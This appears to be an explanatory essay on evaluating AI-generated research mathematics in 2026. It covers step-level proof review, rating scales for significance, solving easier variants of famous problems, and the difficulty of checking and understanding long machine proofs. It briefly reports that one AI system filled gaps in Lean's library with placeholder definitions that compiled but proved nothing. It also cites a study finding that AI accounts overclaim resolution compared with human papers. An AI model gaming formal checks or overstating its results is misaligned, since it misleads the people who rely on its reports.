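An AI reviewer that reads a whole proof at once can miss a false claim if the text around it looks rigorous. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) instead has a model rewrite each step in more detail and list what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside sources and what is routine. The model can reject a step only by pointing to a specific error, and must then reconsider whether the error is real. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step.

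Sun tested this on 21 proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid, most of them from First Proof's first round. An ordinary AI review caught eight of the ten invalid proofs but missed two that presented false mathematical facts in a convincing format. The step-by-step review rejected all ten, but because it was stricter, it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. With so few proofs, this is only modest evidence that the step-by-step method is safer.

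#### An unstated convention in problem 7

One of the three valid proofs answered problem 7 from First Proof's first round (not the topology problem 7 from the second). The problem concerns a group Γ inside a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. The proof needs Γ to be linear, meaning that matrices of some fixed size can represent its elements faithfully. The general definition does not guarantee this, but specialists in the area assume it, so neither the problem nor the proof mentioned it.

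The proof is complete for a reader who knows the convention, but under the general definition it covers only a special case and has a gap. The ordinary AI review accepted the proof without identifying the gap. The step-by-step review identified the missing assumption but did not add it, so it could not verify the proof.

The experts were right to accept the proof, since the convention was part of the intended problem. But the stricter reviewer had found a real ambiguity in the wording, which adding the word "linear" would have removed. Telling AI reviewers to be more lenient could do harm, because a reviewer that freely adds assumptions could also accept a proof of a special case as a proof of the whole problem. Someone who knows the field has to decide which assumptions belong to the problem.

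### Grading importance and the AI's share

Evaluators use several scales to describe how significant a correct answer would be. Contributors to FrontierMath's open problems rate each problem in advance, from moderately interesting within a subfield up to a breakthrough. One problem in the top grade is to find an algorithm that determines whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that it can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

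Wang and colleagues use four levels of difficulty for their benchmark of mostly unsolved problems:

- **Level 0:** people have already solved the problem.
- **Level 1:** known techniques will probably be enough.
- **Level 2:** a solution needs significant new insights.
- **Level 3:** a solution would be a major breakthrough.

They describe these levels as a guide because the levels depend on the judgement of the people who built the benchmark. A level 1 problem can turn out to be hard, and an easy argument can settle a problem that everybody expected to need new ideas.

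Feng and colleagues grade the importance of Aletheia's results after the fact on a five-level scale (negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, major advance and landmark breakthrough). They rate the AI's share of the work separately, on a three-level scale (primarily human, human–AI collaboration and essentially autonomous). They rate Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 as essentially autonomous but of only minor novelty. Separate scales keep readers from thinking a small theorem is important because the AI worked independently, or from overlooking how much people contributed to an important one.

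The criteria for calling a solution collaborative or autonomous can change. In September 2026, Epoch AI changed its rule for counting solutions found by people and AI together, so counts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

Each of these ratings applies to one particular statement. If a system solves a special case of a problem whose solution would be rated a breakthrough, someone has to rate the special case separately.

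### Questions to ask about an announcement

A reader who cannot check a proof can still look for answers to six questions:

1. What exact statement did the system prove or disprove, and does it settle the whole problem?
2. Who wrote that statement, and did they do so before the solution existed?
3. Who has checked the proof, apart from the people announcing it?
4. Has someone who knows the field looked for an earlier solution?
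5. What do specialists think the result is worth?
6. How many problems and attempts did it take, at what cost, and how much did people help?

OpenAI's 20 May 2026 announcement about the planar unit distance problem is a good example to try them on. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, as in two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, a suitably scaled square grid has more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The usual form of the conjecture is that, for every ε > 0, any arrangement has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough.

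Disproving the conjecture requires a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with more than n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. OpenAI's model found such sets, so it refuted the full conjecture. The restriction to the plane is essential, because the same claim is easy to refute in four dimensions. There, two circles of radius 1/√2 can share a centre and lie in planes where every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Any point on one circle is then at distance √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 from any point on the other, so placing half the points on each circle gives n²/4 pairs. The disproof in the plane leaves open Erdős's original question of how large the number of pairs can be. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this number is at most a constant times n^(4/3).

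**Who wrote it and when.** Erdős did, 80 years earlier. Neither OpenAI nor its model could have chosen a convenient reading.

Nine mathematicians, including Bloom and Timothy Gowers, published a companion paper on the same day. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay about preserving mathematical expertise, that they verified the argument, simplified it and put it into a form other mathematicians could use. Lean added less assurance at first. One team's system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholder definitions that compiled but proved nothing. Another team completed a version that assumed the two deepest theorems the argument uses. Those theorems are well established, so assuming them gives mathematicians little reason to doubt the result, but it means the Lean check does not cover the whole proof.

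**Whether it was new.** The conjecture was famous, and *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that it had prompted numerous papers and partial results, so specialists would very probably have known if it had already been disproved. The model's argument also used tools from algebraic number theory, a field developed for quite different purposes, so it was more than a small change to an earlier attempt.

**What specialists think.** Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, calls this and two other AI solutions to Erdős problems a "watershed moment".

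**Attempts, cost and help.** The case is weakest here. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites the result as one of several impressive demonstrations that fall short of a systematic study. It raises Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help. The companion paper could confirm that the conjecture is false without showing how often the same model would succeed on similarly difficult problems.

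## When solving an easier version is progress

OpenAI's unit-distance result settled exactly the conjecture that specialists had worked on, so they could judge it by the conjecture's reputation. A solved variant needs a separate judgement, because it may lack whatever gave the original its reputation. The argument that such a result is not progress runs as follows:

1. The intended problem matters because of some feature.
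2. The variant lacks that feature.
3. Solving a problem without the feature leaves what mattered untouched.
4. So solving the variant is not progress.

One way to state Luis Silvestre's objection to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is that the forced problem lets an external force help destroy the fluid's smoothness, and so leaves out the feature of a fluid doing this on its own.

### Testing the premises

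Famous problems usually matter for several reasons, not just one, as the argument assumes. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay on a blog about theoretical computer science, gives two reasons why mathematicians prize solutions to open problems: a solution is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting, and with luck it contains a technique that works elsewhere. Sometimes the answer itself hardly matters. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Quanta Magazine's panel discussion *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that Fermat's Last Theorem has no consequences in itself. Its value came from the work it prompted, beginning with the discovery that numbers in some extended number systems factor in more than one way.

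A variant can lack one of these features and keep another. Nobody had tried and failed to solve the easier version of Erdős problem 124, and a standard argument settled it, so solving it showed little about the solver and produced no new technique. The forced Navier–Stokes problem had been on an official list for 26 years, and solving it took a new construction.

It can be quite clear whether a variant lacks a particular feature. Charles Fefferman made a similar point about containers, telling Quanta Magazine that if a flow blows up inside a container, its interaction with the walls may be responsible, but without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". An outside force may likewise be responsible for a blowup, so Silvestre is right that the forced problem lacks the feature he cares about.

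The third premise is the weak point, because a theorem about one problem can change what people know about another without settling it. In 2014 Terence Tao proved that solutions to an altered fluid equation can blow up. No fluid obeys that equation, so nobody needed the result for its own sake, but researchers learned from it which arguments about real fluids to abandon. The claim that a variant contributed nothing is justified only if someone has looked for effects like this and found none.

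### Weakening a problem on purpose

George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a guide to solving mathematical problems, advises a reader who is stuck to try an easier related problem, for example by keeping part of the condition and dropping the rest. One of its examples is the problem of drawing a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides.

1. Drop the requirement that the last corner touch the right-hand side. Many squares now satisfy the condition, and they are easy to draw.
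2. Draw a few of different sizes. Their free corners all lie on one straight line through the triangle's bottom left corner.
3. Extend that line to the right-hand side. The point where they meet is the missing corner of the required square.

The easier problem has a family of solutions, and restoring the dropped condition picks out the right one. Here the solver returns to the original problem within minutes, but in research that may take decades or never happen.

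Number theorists have long suspected that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved the weaker statement that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed limit before. Zhang also solved an easier version of a second problem. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had shown that a fixed limit would follow from an assumption about how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders when divided by large numbers. Nobody could prove the assumption, so Zhang proved it only for divisors with no large prime factors and showed that this was enough.

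Within about a year, other mathematicians had reduced the bound from 70 million to 246, using a method of James Maynard's that does not need Zhang's theorem about remainders. Methods of this kind cannot lower the bound to 2 without a further idea, because they do not reliably distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. Mathematicians still regard Zhang's result as a great advance, although it was not most of a proof of the twin prime conjecture and the best later bound does not rely on it, because it established that a fixed limit exists and prompted a lot of work on improving it.

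Tao's 2014 theorem also suggested a more ambitious construction. *Terence Tao Proposal* (2014), a blog post that reproduces a section of the paper, describes the altered flow as behaving like a self-replicating machine. Parts of the flow act as logic gates, which run a kind of program until the flow abruptly makes a smaller, faster copy of itself and erases almost all of the old one. Tao asked whether someone could do the same with the true equations, an idea that Quanta Magazine's *A Fluid New Path in Grand Math Challenge* (2014) called speculative. The unforced blowup of November 2026 also repeats itself at ever smaller scales, but Tao's outline of the proof does not mention logic gates. The theorem was useful at once because it showed which proofs would fail, but the construction it suggested does not seem to have led to the eventual solution.

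In *Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos used the term "problem-shift" for cases in which researchers solve a different problem from the one they started with. He treated these shifts as a normal part of research. He called a shift progressive if the new problem is more interesting than the original, and degenerating if it is less interesting. In the extreme case of degeneration, researchers solve only problems they created while working on the original one.

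Taken literally, this would make Zhang's theorem a degenerating shift, since a gap of 70 million is less interesting than a gap of 2. The distinction works better for a series of results than for a single one. Quanta Magazine traces the current belief in fluid blowup to 2013 work by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on frictionless fluid in a cylinder. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa did without the walls but needed a rough force. By September 2026 a smooth force was enough, and by November no force was needed, even for a fluid with friction. Each variant relied less on walls or forces than the one before, which is a good sign that the series is progressive. Finding Hadamard matrices one order at a time would be a degenerating series if nobody learned from the matrices how to construct others.

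### Five criteria

Lakatos leaves open what makes one problem more interesting than another. These five questions are more specific:

- **Logical distance:** what would someone still have to prove to get from the variant to the intended problem?
- **Method:** do the ideas in the solution work on the intended problem?
- **Belief:** does the result change what experts expect the answer to the intended problem to be?
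- **Interest in its own right:** would people want the answer if the famous problem did not exist?
- **Candor:** did the people announcing the result explain the difference?

Logical distance is attractive as a criterion because it is the only one a mathematical proof can settle, but it is a poor guide to value. Blowup in Tao's altered equation does not imply blowup in the real one, or vice versa. The 2014 theorem therefore does badly on logical distance, but it does well on method because it rules out certain proofs for a reason that applies directly to the real equation.

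By contrast, the theorem about two thirds of the zeta function's zeros has a simple logical relation to the Riemann hypothesis, since it is a weaker form of a known consequence of the hypothesis. But Alpöge and Furman explained why their method could not prove the hypothesis itself. The result therefore fails the test of method, although they were candid about this limit.

Judging whether a method carries over usually takes time. When Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, Tao called it "a remarkable achievement", even though the equations leave out friction and the force helped produce the blowup. He praised them for pushing a promising approach further than its inventors had. The next day, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* warned that nobody knew whether the proof for fluids with friction, which the Navier–Stokes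 equations describe, could work without the force. Both judgements hold up, because similar ideas worked for the unforced Euler equations, but the unforced Navier–Stokes proof used a different approach.

#### How much a variant should change expectations

Unforced blowup would make statement C of the official problem true. So if a rational expert learns that C is true and learns nothing else, their confidence in unforced blowup can only rise.

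Suppose an expert thinks that unforced blowup has a 70% chance of being possible. If it is impossible, the expert gives forced blowup a 50% chance. These numbers are made up. After a proof of forced blowup, the probability of unforced blowup becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%.

Solving a variant changes beliefs most when the answer is surprising. If the expert had already been 95% sure of forced blowup, even assuming that unforced blowup never happens, the probability of unforced blowup would rise only to about 71%.

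By September 2026, experts widely expected Navier-Stokes blowup with a smooth force, as Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* hours before OpenAI's announcement. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes." Much of this change in belief came from work on earlier variants of the problem.

The details of a proof can also make experts doubt the harder version of a problem, even when the theorem seems to support it. Some specialists saw how heavily OpenAI's construction relied on an external force and began to wonder whether only forced flows could blow up.

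#### Interest and candor

The Jacobian counterexample is interesting in its own right, since Keller had asked about every dimension. But it does little to change what people believe, because it confirmed what many already suspected and gives no direct evidence about dimension two.

People who have just solved a variant have a motive to find it interesting, so opinions from before it was solved are better evidence of its interest. Keller's question from 1939 is evidence of that kind. Zhang's theorem also has such evidence, because specialists had already tried and failed to prove bounded gaps between primes.

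Outsiders rely on candor to apply the other criteria, although it adds nothing to the theorem itself. Ding (2026) tried to measure something close to candor in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, using text classifiers to compare accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts scored about one standard deviation higher on claiming to resolve the problem. The human papers scored 0.72 higher on stating assumptions and limits, 1.18 higher on explaining methods and 1.09 higher on raising further questions.

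These differences may not be due to AI. Ding chose problems on which AI sources reported a solution or a substantial advance, while many of the earlier human papers reported only partial results. A paper that leaves a problem open will naturally contain less about resolving it and more about what to try next. A fairer comparison would use papers in which people solved a problem. Ding's labels are still a good model of candor. Ding calls the forced Navier–Stokes result a "specified-form resolution" and the unforced Euler result a "resolution".

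### What a variant shows about AI ability

The difficulty of what a system proved is evidence of its ability, after accounting for the attempts, computing and help it had. This evidence doesn't depend on how close the theorem is to the intended problem. OpenAI's forced blowup required a long construction that no person had completed, so it was strong evidence of ability even for readers who disliked the use of a force. *Math after AI* notes that solving an open problem is a straightforward way to answer people who think AI cannot do research-level mathematics. Solving a variant that experts had tried and failed to solve answers them equally well.

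It also matters who chose the variant. Much of Zhang's achievement lay in finding a weaker assumption that he could prove and that was still strong enough for his result. OpenAI's staff suggested the four official Navier–Stokes statements to their agents, so the decision to attempt the forced version is little evidence of the system's judgement. If a system chose a weaker version by itself and that version proved fruitful, that would be evidence that it can also choose useful variants.

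Counting solved variants is less informative. Kontorovich pointed out that a system that solves 1% of 1,000 problems produces ten good papers, a fantastic year's work for a person. But a 1% success rate means the system would probably fail on any one problem a mathematician picked in advance. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, also on the panel, added that the first time a model answers a question is a milestone, but the seventh is far less interesting.

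### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI results often complain that critics change the standard after each success. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of chess. People considered chess skill a good measure of intelligence, but largely abandoned that test after programs beat the masters by searching through moves. The paper also said that deep conjectures were beyond the reach of a completely autonomous AI, which was no longer true by the end of the year.

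On this view, Silvestre's objection is another change of standard, in which critics said a Millennium Prize problem was the wrong problem after a machine had solved it. The usual reply is that experts already preferred the version without a force. Tao's post of 7 September supports this reply, since it treats blowup with a force and blowup without one as separate goals. Scientific American also reported that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem.

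But the magazine's explanation weakens the reply. Experts left the force out because they assumed that any blowup would be the same with or without it, so leaving it out was not a statement in advance that a solution relying on it would count for less. And Fefferman, whose text includes the force, was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

One way to test an objection is to ask whether the critic would make it about a human proof. Silvestre's objection passes, because it would apply equally if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had reached a smooth force for Navier–Stokes by themselves. Lowering one's estimate of a problem's difficulty after seeing a simple proof can also pass, because mathematicians have always done this. A mathematician's note published by Epoch AI warned that the difficulty of some of its open problems might have to be "adjusted with hindsight". Calling a problem easy merely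 because a machine solved it fails the test.

So Silvestre had good reason to say that the more important mathematical question was open. That reason would not have justified denying that AI had settled the official problem, or that settling it was hard.

The unforced proof arrived ten weeks later. It showed that AI could help with the harder question as well as the easier one with a force, although two mathematicians directed the work. The critics were right to distinguish the two questions, since the harder one needed a different construction. That also makes it difficult to describe OpenAI's theorem as a step towards the unforced proof. The theorem is now redundant as an answer to the official question, but it still provides a different kind of blowup and a method that other people have continued to study.

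### Can a quick solution do harm?

All of this assumes that a solution is at worst worthless. Tao has argued that it can be worse than that. On 3 September, in a thread excerpted in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), he described a company that solves Navier–Stokes internally with enormous computing power and does not reveal how. The problem would then be solved with almost nothing added to mathematics. His argument, spread over several posts that week, goes roughly like this:

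1. Mathematicians pose most problems in pure mathematics because work on them tends to develop the field. They seldom need the answer for its own sake.
2. Problems that have this effect are scarce.
3. A quick solution can end the work on a problem before the benefits have arrived.
4. Such a solution may therefore leave mathematics worse off, especially if nobody outside can see how the solver reached it.

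Good problems are scarce even though anyone can invent endless problems, so the second step is less odd than it looks. Tao compares this to a country that is surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Computing some extremely distant digit of pi is an open problem, but nobody would learn anything from it. A good problem is just hard enough that current methods fail in an instructive way.

Researchers find such problems by noticing where their methods stop working. Tao argues that AI has reduced the differences in difficulty in many areas, so this signal is disappearing. Companies make this worse by not publishing their failures, which would show where the new limits are. He also fears for open science, because researchers have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves if a rumour of progress can set off a massive AI effort on the same problem.

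This argument gives a reason to prefer variants, because solving one leaves the intended problem open for people to learn from. OpenAI's forced theorem left it open for ten weeks, during which specialists proved new results about what the force was doing. But students and newcomers also practise on variants, and a system that solves all the easier versions takes away that practice even if it leaves the famous problem unsolved.

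In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) quotes Tao's argument but is still cautiously optimistic. He has dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models cannot solve, and expects to be able to invent harder ones if they do. This is only partly reassuring because, as the comparison with drinking water shows, harder problems need not be more instructive. Baker's stronger point is that solving problems is a small part of what mathematicians do, and they will still have definitions to find, theories to build and subjects to connect. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes changing academic rewards to match, by giving new and compelling explanations the kind of credit that proofs of open problems have had.

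The best reply is that people can learn from a solution after it exists, sometimes quickly. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the AI systems he has used already produce "beautiful new ideas" as well as impressive calculations. Kontorovich gave the example that, a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, people used ideas from its argument to settle the sum-product problem, which he called completely unrelated. That problem asks, roughly, whether a set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products. Work on one famous problem had led to progress on another, as Tao says it should, even though AI had done the first part.

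One example cannot show that this is typical. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. The "so far" was justified, because by the end of November other people had simplified the proof and found out how small its force could be. They could do this because OpenAI had published an argument that specialists could read. The reply does not address Tao's worry about secrecy, and it is weaker for proofs that nobody can yet follow. Tao expected that it would take some time to turn Alpöge's Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis into ideas people could use.

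## Hard-to-read proofs and what they justify believing

People may call a mathematical result hard because the problem was hard to solve, the proof is hard to check or the proof is hard to understand. A result that is hard in one of these ways is often easy in another. The Jacobian conjecture stood for 87 years before Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude, but a computer can check the counterexample in seconds, and mathematicians explained it within four days. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years. One independent program accepted Alpöge's proof of it in 28 minutes, but twelve days after the release, written accounts of the argument still left its hardest step unproved.

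### How hard the problem was

The usual measure of a problem's difficulty is how many years it was open, but this is informative only if people were trying to solve it. Erdős problem 124 was open for almost 30 years, apparently because nobody had seriously tried it. Counting serious attempts would be better, but mathematicians rarely publish their failures, and the attempts may have been on a different variant. The forced Navier–Stokes problem was on the official list for 26 years, but most people who looked for a blowup were looking for one without a force.

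Forecasts made before the solution are another measure of a problem's difficulty. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected the problem to last until about 2035. In July they had expected the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. Such forecasts also depend on how fast people expect AI to improve, so they can change, as they did between July and November, without the problem becoming any easier.

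The cost of computing depends on who is paying, even though computing seems more objective. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost a customer between several million and ten million dollars. The estimate includes a guess that OpenAI itself spent about one million, though company executives spoke of "millions". The amount of computing also depends on how wasteful the search was. Arno van den Essen later reached essentially the same Jacobian counterexample by hand, although he had the advantage of knowing one existed.

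### How hard the proof is to check

People usually measure the length of a proof in ordinary language by its number of pages. Alpöge first said that a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real one is about 60,000. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

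Alpöge also admitted that he had made no effort to keep the proof short, and wrote "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Luke Sernau's Lean rewrite supports this, since its compact edition has less than 1/200 as many lines as the original. But Rubinstein notes that the rewrite also has a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact one. The same underlying argument can be much longer or shorter depending on how someone writes it.

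Checking times are also hard to compare. Rubinstein's check of the compact edition took five hours, compared with 28 minutes for the much larger original, because it ran six kernels and used a different machine. Neither figure includes the time people spend reading the statement and its definitions.

A short proof in ordinary language can be less trustworthy than a very long one in Lean. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems in the proof.

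The total amount of checking matters too. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of AI agents work on five areas of optimization and physical science for a few weeks, and estimated that a full review of the output would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed. They are concerned because journals rely on authors to check their own work first, and an author who produces more than they can read has skipped that check.

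### How hard the proof is to understand

One measure of understanding is how long it takes for an expert other than the author to be able to explain the proof. That time depends on how many experts try and when they first see the proof. Nine mathematicians explained the unit-distance disproof on the day OpenAI announced it, so they must have seen it earlier. "Explain" is also vague, since an expert may be able to describe a proof's strategy long before following the details.

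Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, instead measured the proofs themselves, compiling 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's library and comparing them with Mathlib. A good intermediate claim shortens a proof because the author proves it once and uses it several times. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it never repeated a piece of reasoning, and what share of that saving it achieved. That share was 73% for Mathlib and 31% for OpenAI's proofs. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof larger, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

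Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, which produce long stretches of proof. Among proofs that use no automation, the shares are 86% and 55%. Mathlib is also an unusually polished library. When Aryal measured how closely the text of different projects matched Mathlib's style, human research projects were much closer to OpenAI's code than to Mathlib. Some of what looks like machine style may therefore just be the style of unrevised work.

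In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established before each one. About 40% of the citations in the models' proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the standard English translation. The models tended to rebuild an argument from the foundations where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem. Their proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words, compared with 314 in the translation.

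That could make a proof more tiring to read, but the citation counts exaggerate the difference. Many of Euclid's definitions are never cited in his own proofs, because he expected readers to know them. About two thirds of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same logical path as the human proof and differed only in how finely they cited their sources.

Neither study asked anyone to read a proof and explain it. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) comes closer. Its readers studied written proofs through an interface that linked each proof to a formal version. With the links, they wrote descriptions of the proofs that an instructor ranked higher, and they answered other questions correctly more often. This suggests that a formal proof can both certify an argument and help people understand it. But at least one of the proofs used only school algebra. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with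 machine-made research proofs, so the best evidence that people understand such a proof is still what they manage to do with it.

### Four proofs of 2026

The table compares four of the year's proofs. The Euler column covers the November paper by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, not OpenAI's earlier proof.

| | Forced Navier–Stokes | Unforced Euler | Unforced Navier–Stokes | Generalized Riemann hypothesis |
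|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open since | 2000, as an official statement | At least the 1930s | The 1930s | 1859, for the zeta function |
| Earlier attempts | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| People and computing | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Three mathematicians with heavy AI use | Two mathematicians with heavy AI use | One mathematician with Claude, over months |
| Written proof | 166 pages | A readable paper | A readable but rough paper | None at release; about 60,000 pages if written out |
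| Lean version | Took 17 hours to write and check | Yes | Yes | 17 million lines, later 76,000 |
| State of digestion | Full account in November, then a simpler proof | Most digested of the three November results | Strategy clear, write-up unfinished | Least digested; partial guides by 2 December |

The last row follows the order in which Tao listed the three results of 20 November. He called the unforced Navier–Stokes paper "technically human-readable" but said someone still had to write a proper, professional version. He noted that the Riemann code's human author could help others understand it.

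All four proofs have passed Lean, so the order has little to do with how sure anyone is that the theorems are true. The order can also change over time. In September, the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) observed that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had read all 166 pages of OpenAI's proof. Two mathematicians read it soon afterwards. The essay described a more worrying possibility, a proof so long and tangled that no human could understand it in a lifetime. The Riemann proof looked like that on 20 November, but five days later it was less than 1/200 as long.

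### How Lei and Ren rewrote OpenAI's proof

OpenAI released its proof on 8 September. Three weeks later, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai posted *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, which explains only how to build the collapsing vortex. Its contents run to page 179, so this half alone is longer than OpenAI's whole paper. Lei and Ren claimed no original mathematical contribution, but they added a simpler model to explain the innermost part of the vortex. They were still revising the paper in late November.

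The other half of the construction is the pulses that make up for a mismatch in the vortex. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains them in about another 100 pages. It uses nothing from Part I except six properties that the vortex must have, so a reader can start with Part II, and anyone who finds a different vortex with the same properties gets a blowup without redoing the work on the pulses. It also compares the pulses with older techniques, such as building irregular fluid flows out of fine oscillations, and drops some intermediate steps. For example, it recalculates one part of the pressure only once in each round of corrections, at the end.

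Their third paper, of 27 November, gives a new proof in about 117 pages of main text. Lei and Ren say they keep two ideas from OpenAI. One is that a change to part of the vortex stays local if five running totals come out the same as before. The other is that two families of pulses can together carry the missing momentum, as long as the vortex is unstable in the right way. They replace much of the rest. For instance, they use a different flow outside the vortex, which makes three stages of the original construction unnecessary. They also work out which features of the vortex control how fast the force fades near the blowup, and prove that the force can be as weak as one likes.

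The process took 80 days. The text first grew from 166 pages to about 280, because explaining a step takes more room than stating it, and shrank only once Lei and Ren knew which steps were unnecessary. By then they could prove something that OpenAI had not, which is better evidence of understanding than the page count. This is only one case, though, and they started from a paper in ordinary mathematical language, while people trying to understand the Riemann proof had to start from code.

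### What a checked proof gives reason to believe

Someone who hears that a computer has checked a proof may conclude that the formal statement is true, that it matches the announced one, and that people now know why it holds. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

Proof checkers like those the Lean and Mathlib communities ran on the Riemann proof give very strong evidence **that the formal statement is true**, and a human reader could add very little. The guarantee for Breitner's checker, con-leche, assumes the usual axioms of set theory, as nearly all of mathematics does.

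Proof checkers cannot confirm **that the proved statement is the one in the announcement**, so the evidence comes from people who have read the statement and its definitions, and from programs that confirm the prover has not altered them. This evidence is weaker for the generalized Riemann hypothesis because, as Artificial Wasteland points out, those statements came with the release itself.

Knowing why a theorem holds takes an argument that someone can follow, and a Lean check of the theorem does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Torres summarizes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem does not match its written proof. The theorem is still true, because the Lean proof establishes it. But anyone who wanted to rely on the written explanation had to check it separately, and Lei and Ren's rewriting is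 much better evidence for that explanation than the Lean check is.

#### What an unread proof can hide

In principle, the statement and its definitions are enough to show what a proof proves, but reading the proof is a useful second check. The solution to the easier version of Erdős problem 124 relies on the number 1 from the start, so a reader can quickly see which version it solves. Similarly, anyone who reads a refutation of the faulty statement about almost perfect numbers will notice that the only counterexample is 0. If that refutation were buried in a million lines of code, the 0 would be very hard to spot, and readers would depend entirely on having understood the statement correctly, which even experts sometimes fail to do.

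If nobody has read the proof of a variant, people also can't tell whether its method would work for the intended problem. Specialists saw that OpenAI's construction needed its force because they could look at what the force did, and Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol then turned this into a theorem. If OpenAI had released only Lean code, people would have known that forced flows can blow up but would have had little idea what this meant for unforced ones.

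The Riemann proof also raises the question of whether its method can prove other results. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as expecting it to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about another family of functions. Other mathematicians need to understand the method before they can judge whether he is right.

### What people could explain about the Riemann proof

By early December several people had worked out the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, splits the argument into 14 components and finds only one really hard estimate among them. Roughly, it goes like this:

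1. Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below about √x for every x in some very distant ranges. This is the hard estimate.
2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would push such a sum above the limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
3. A symmetry of the function pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right. There are therefore none on the left either.

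The guide reports separate Lean checks showing that the estimate implies the hypothesis. Mathematicians have long used this kind of reasoning, but the proof of the estimate is new. It chains together about √x transformations called theta lifts, or about a thousand when x is one million.

Written accounts do not prove the estimate. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and extended it to 265 pages the next day. It reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but states that a crucial arithmetic bound "is not derived here". So mathematicians could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still relied on Lean for the estimate itself.

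Dividing a proof up like this is a sensible way to start. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) similarly recommends isolating manageable pieces of long machine-made proofs and deriving them again by familiar methods. The remaining piece may take much longer. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years.

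### Older proofs that nobody could fully check

Long before AI could write proofs, mathematicians were arguing about proofs too long for one person to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing more than four colors. Readers could follow the strategy but could not check all the cases by hand.

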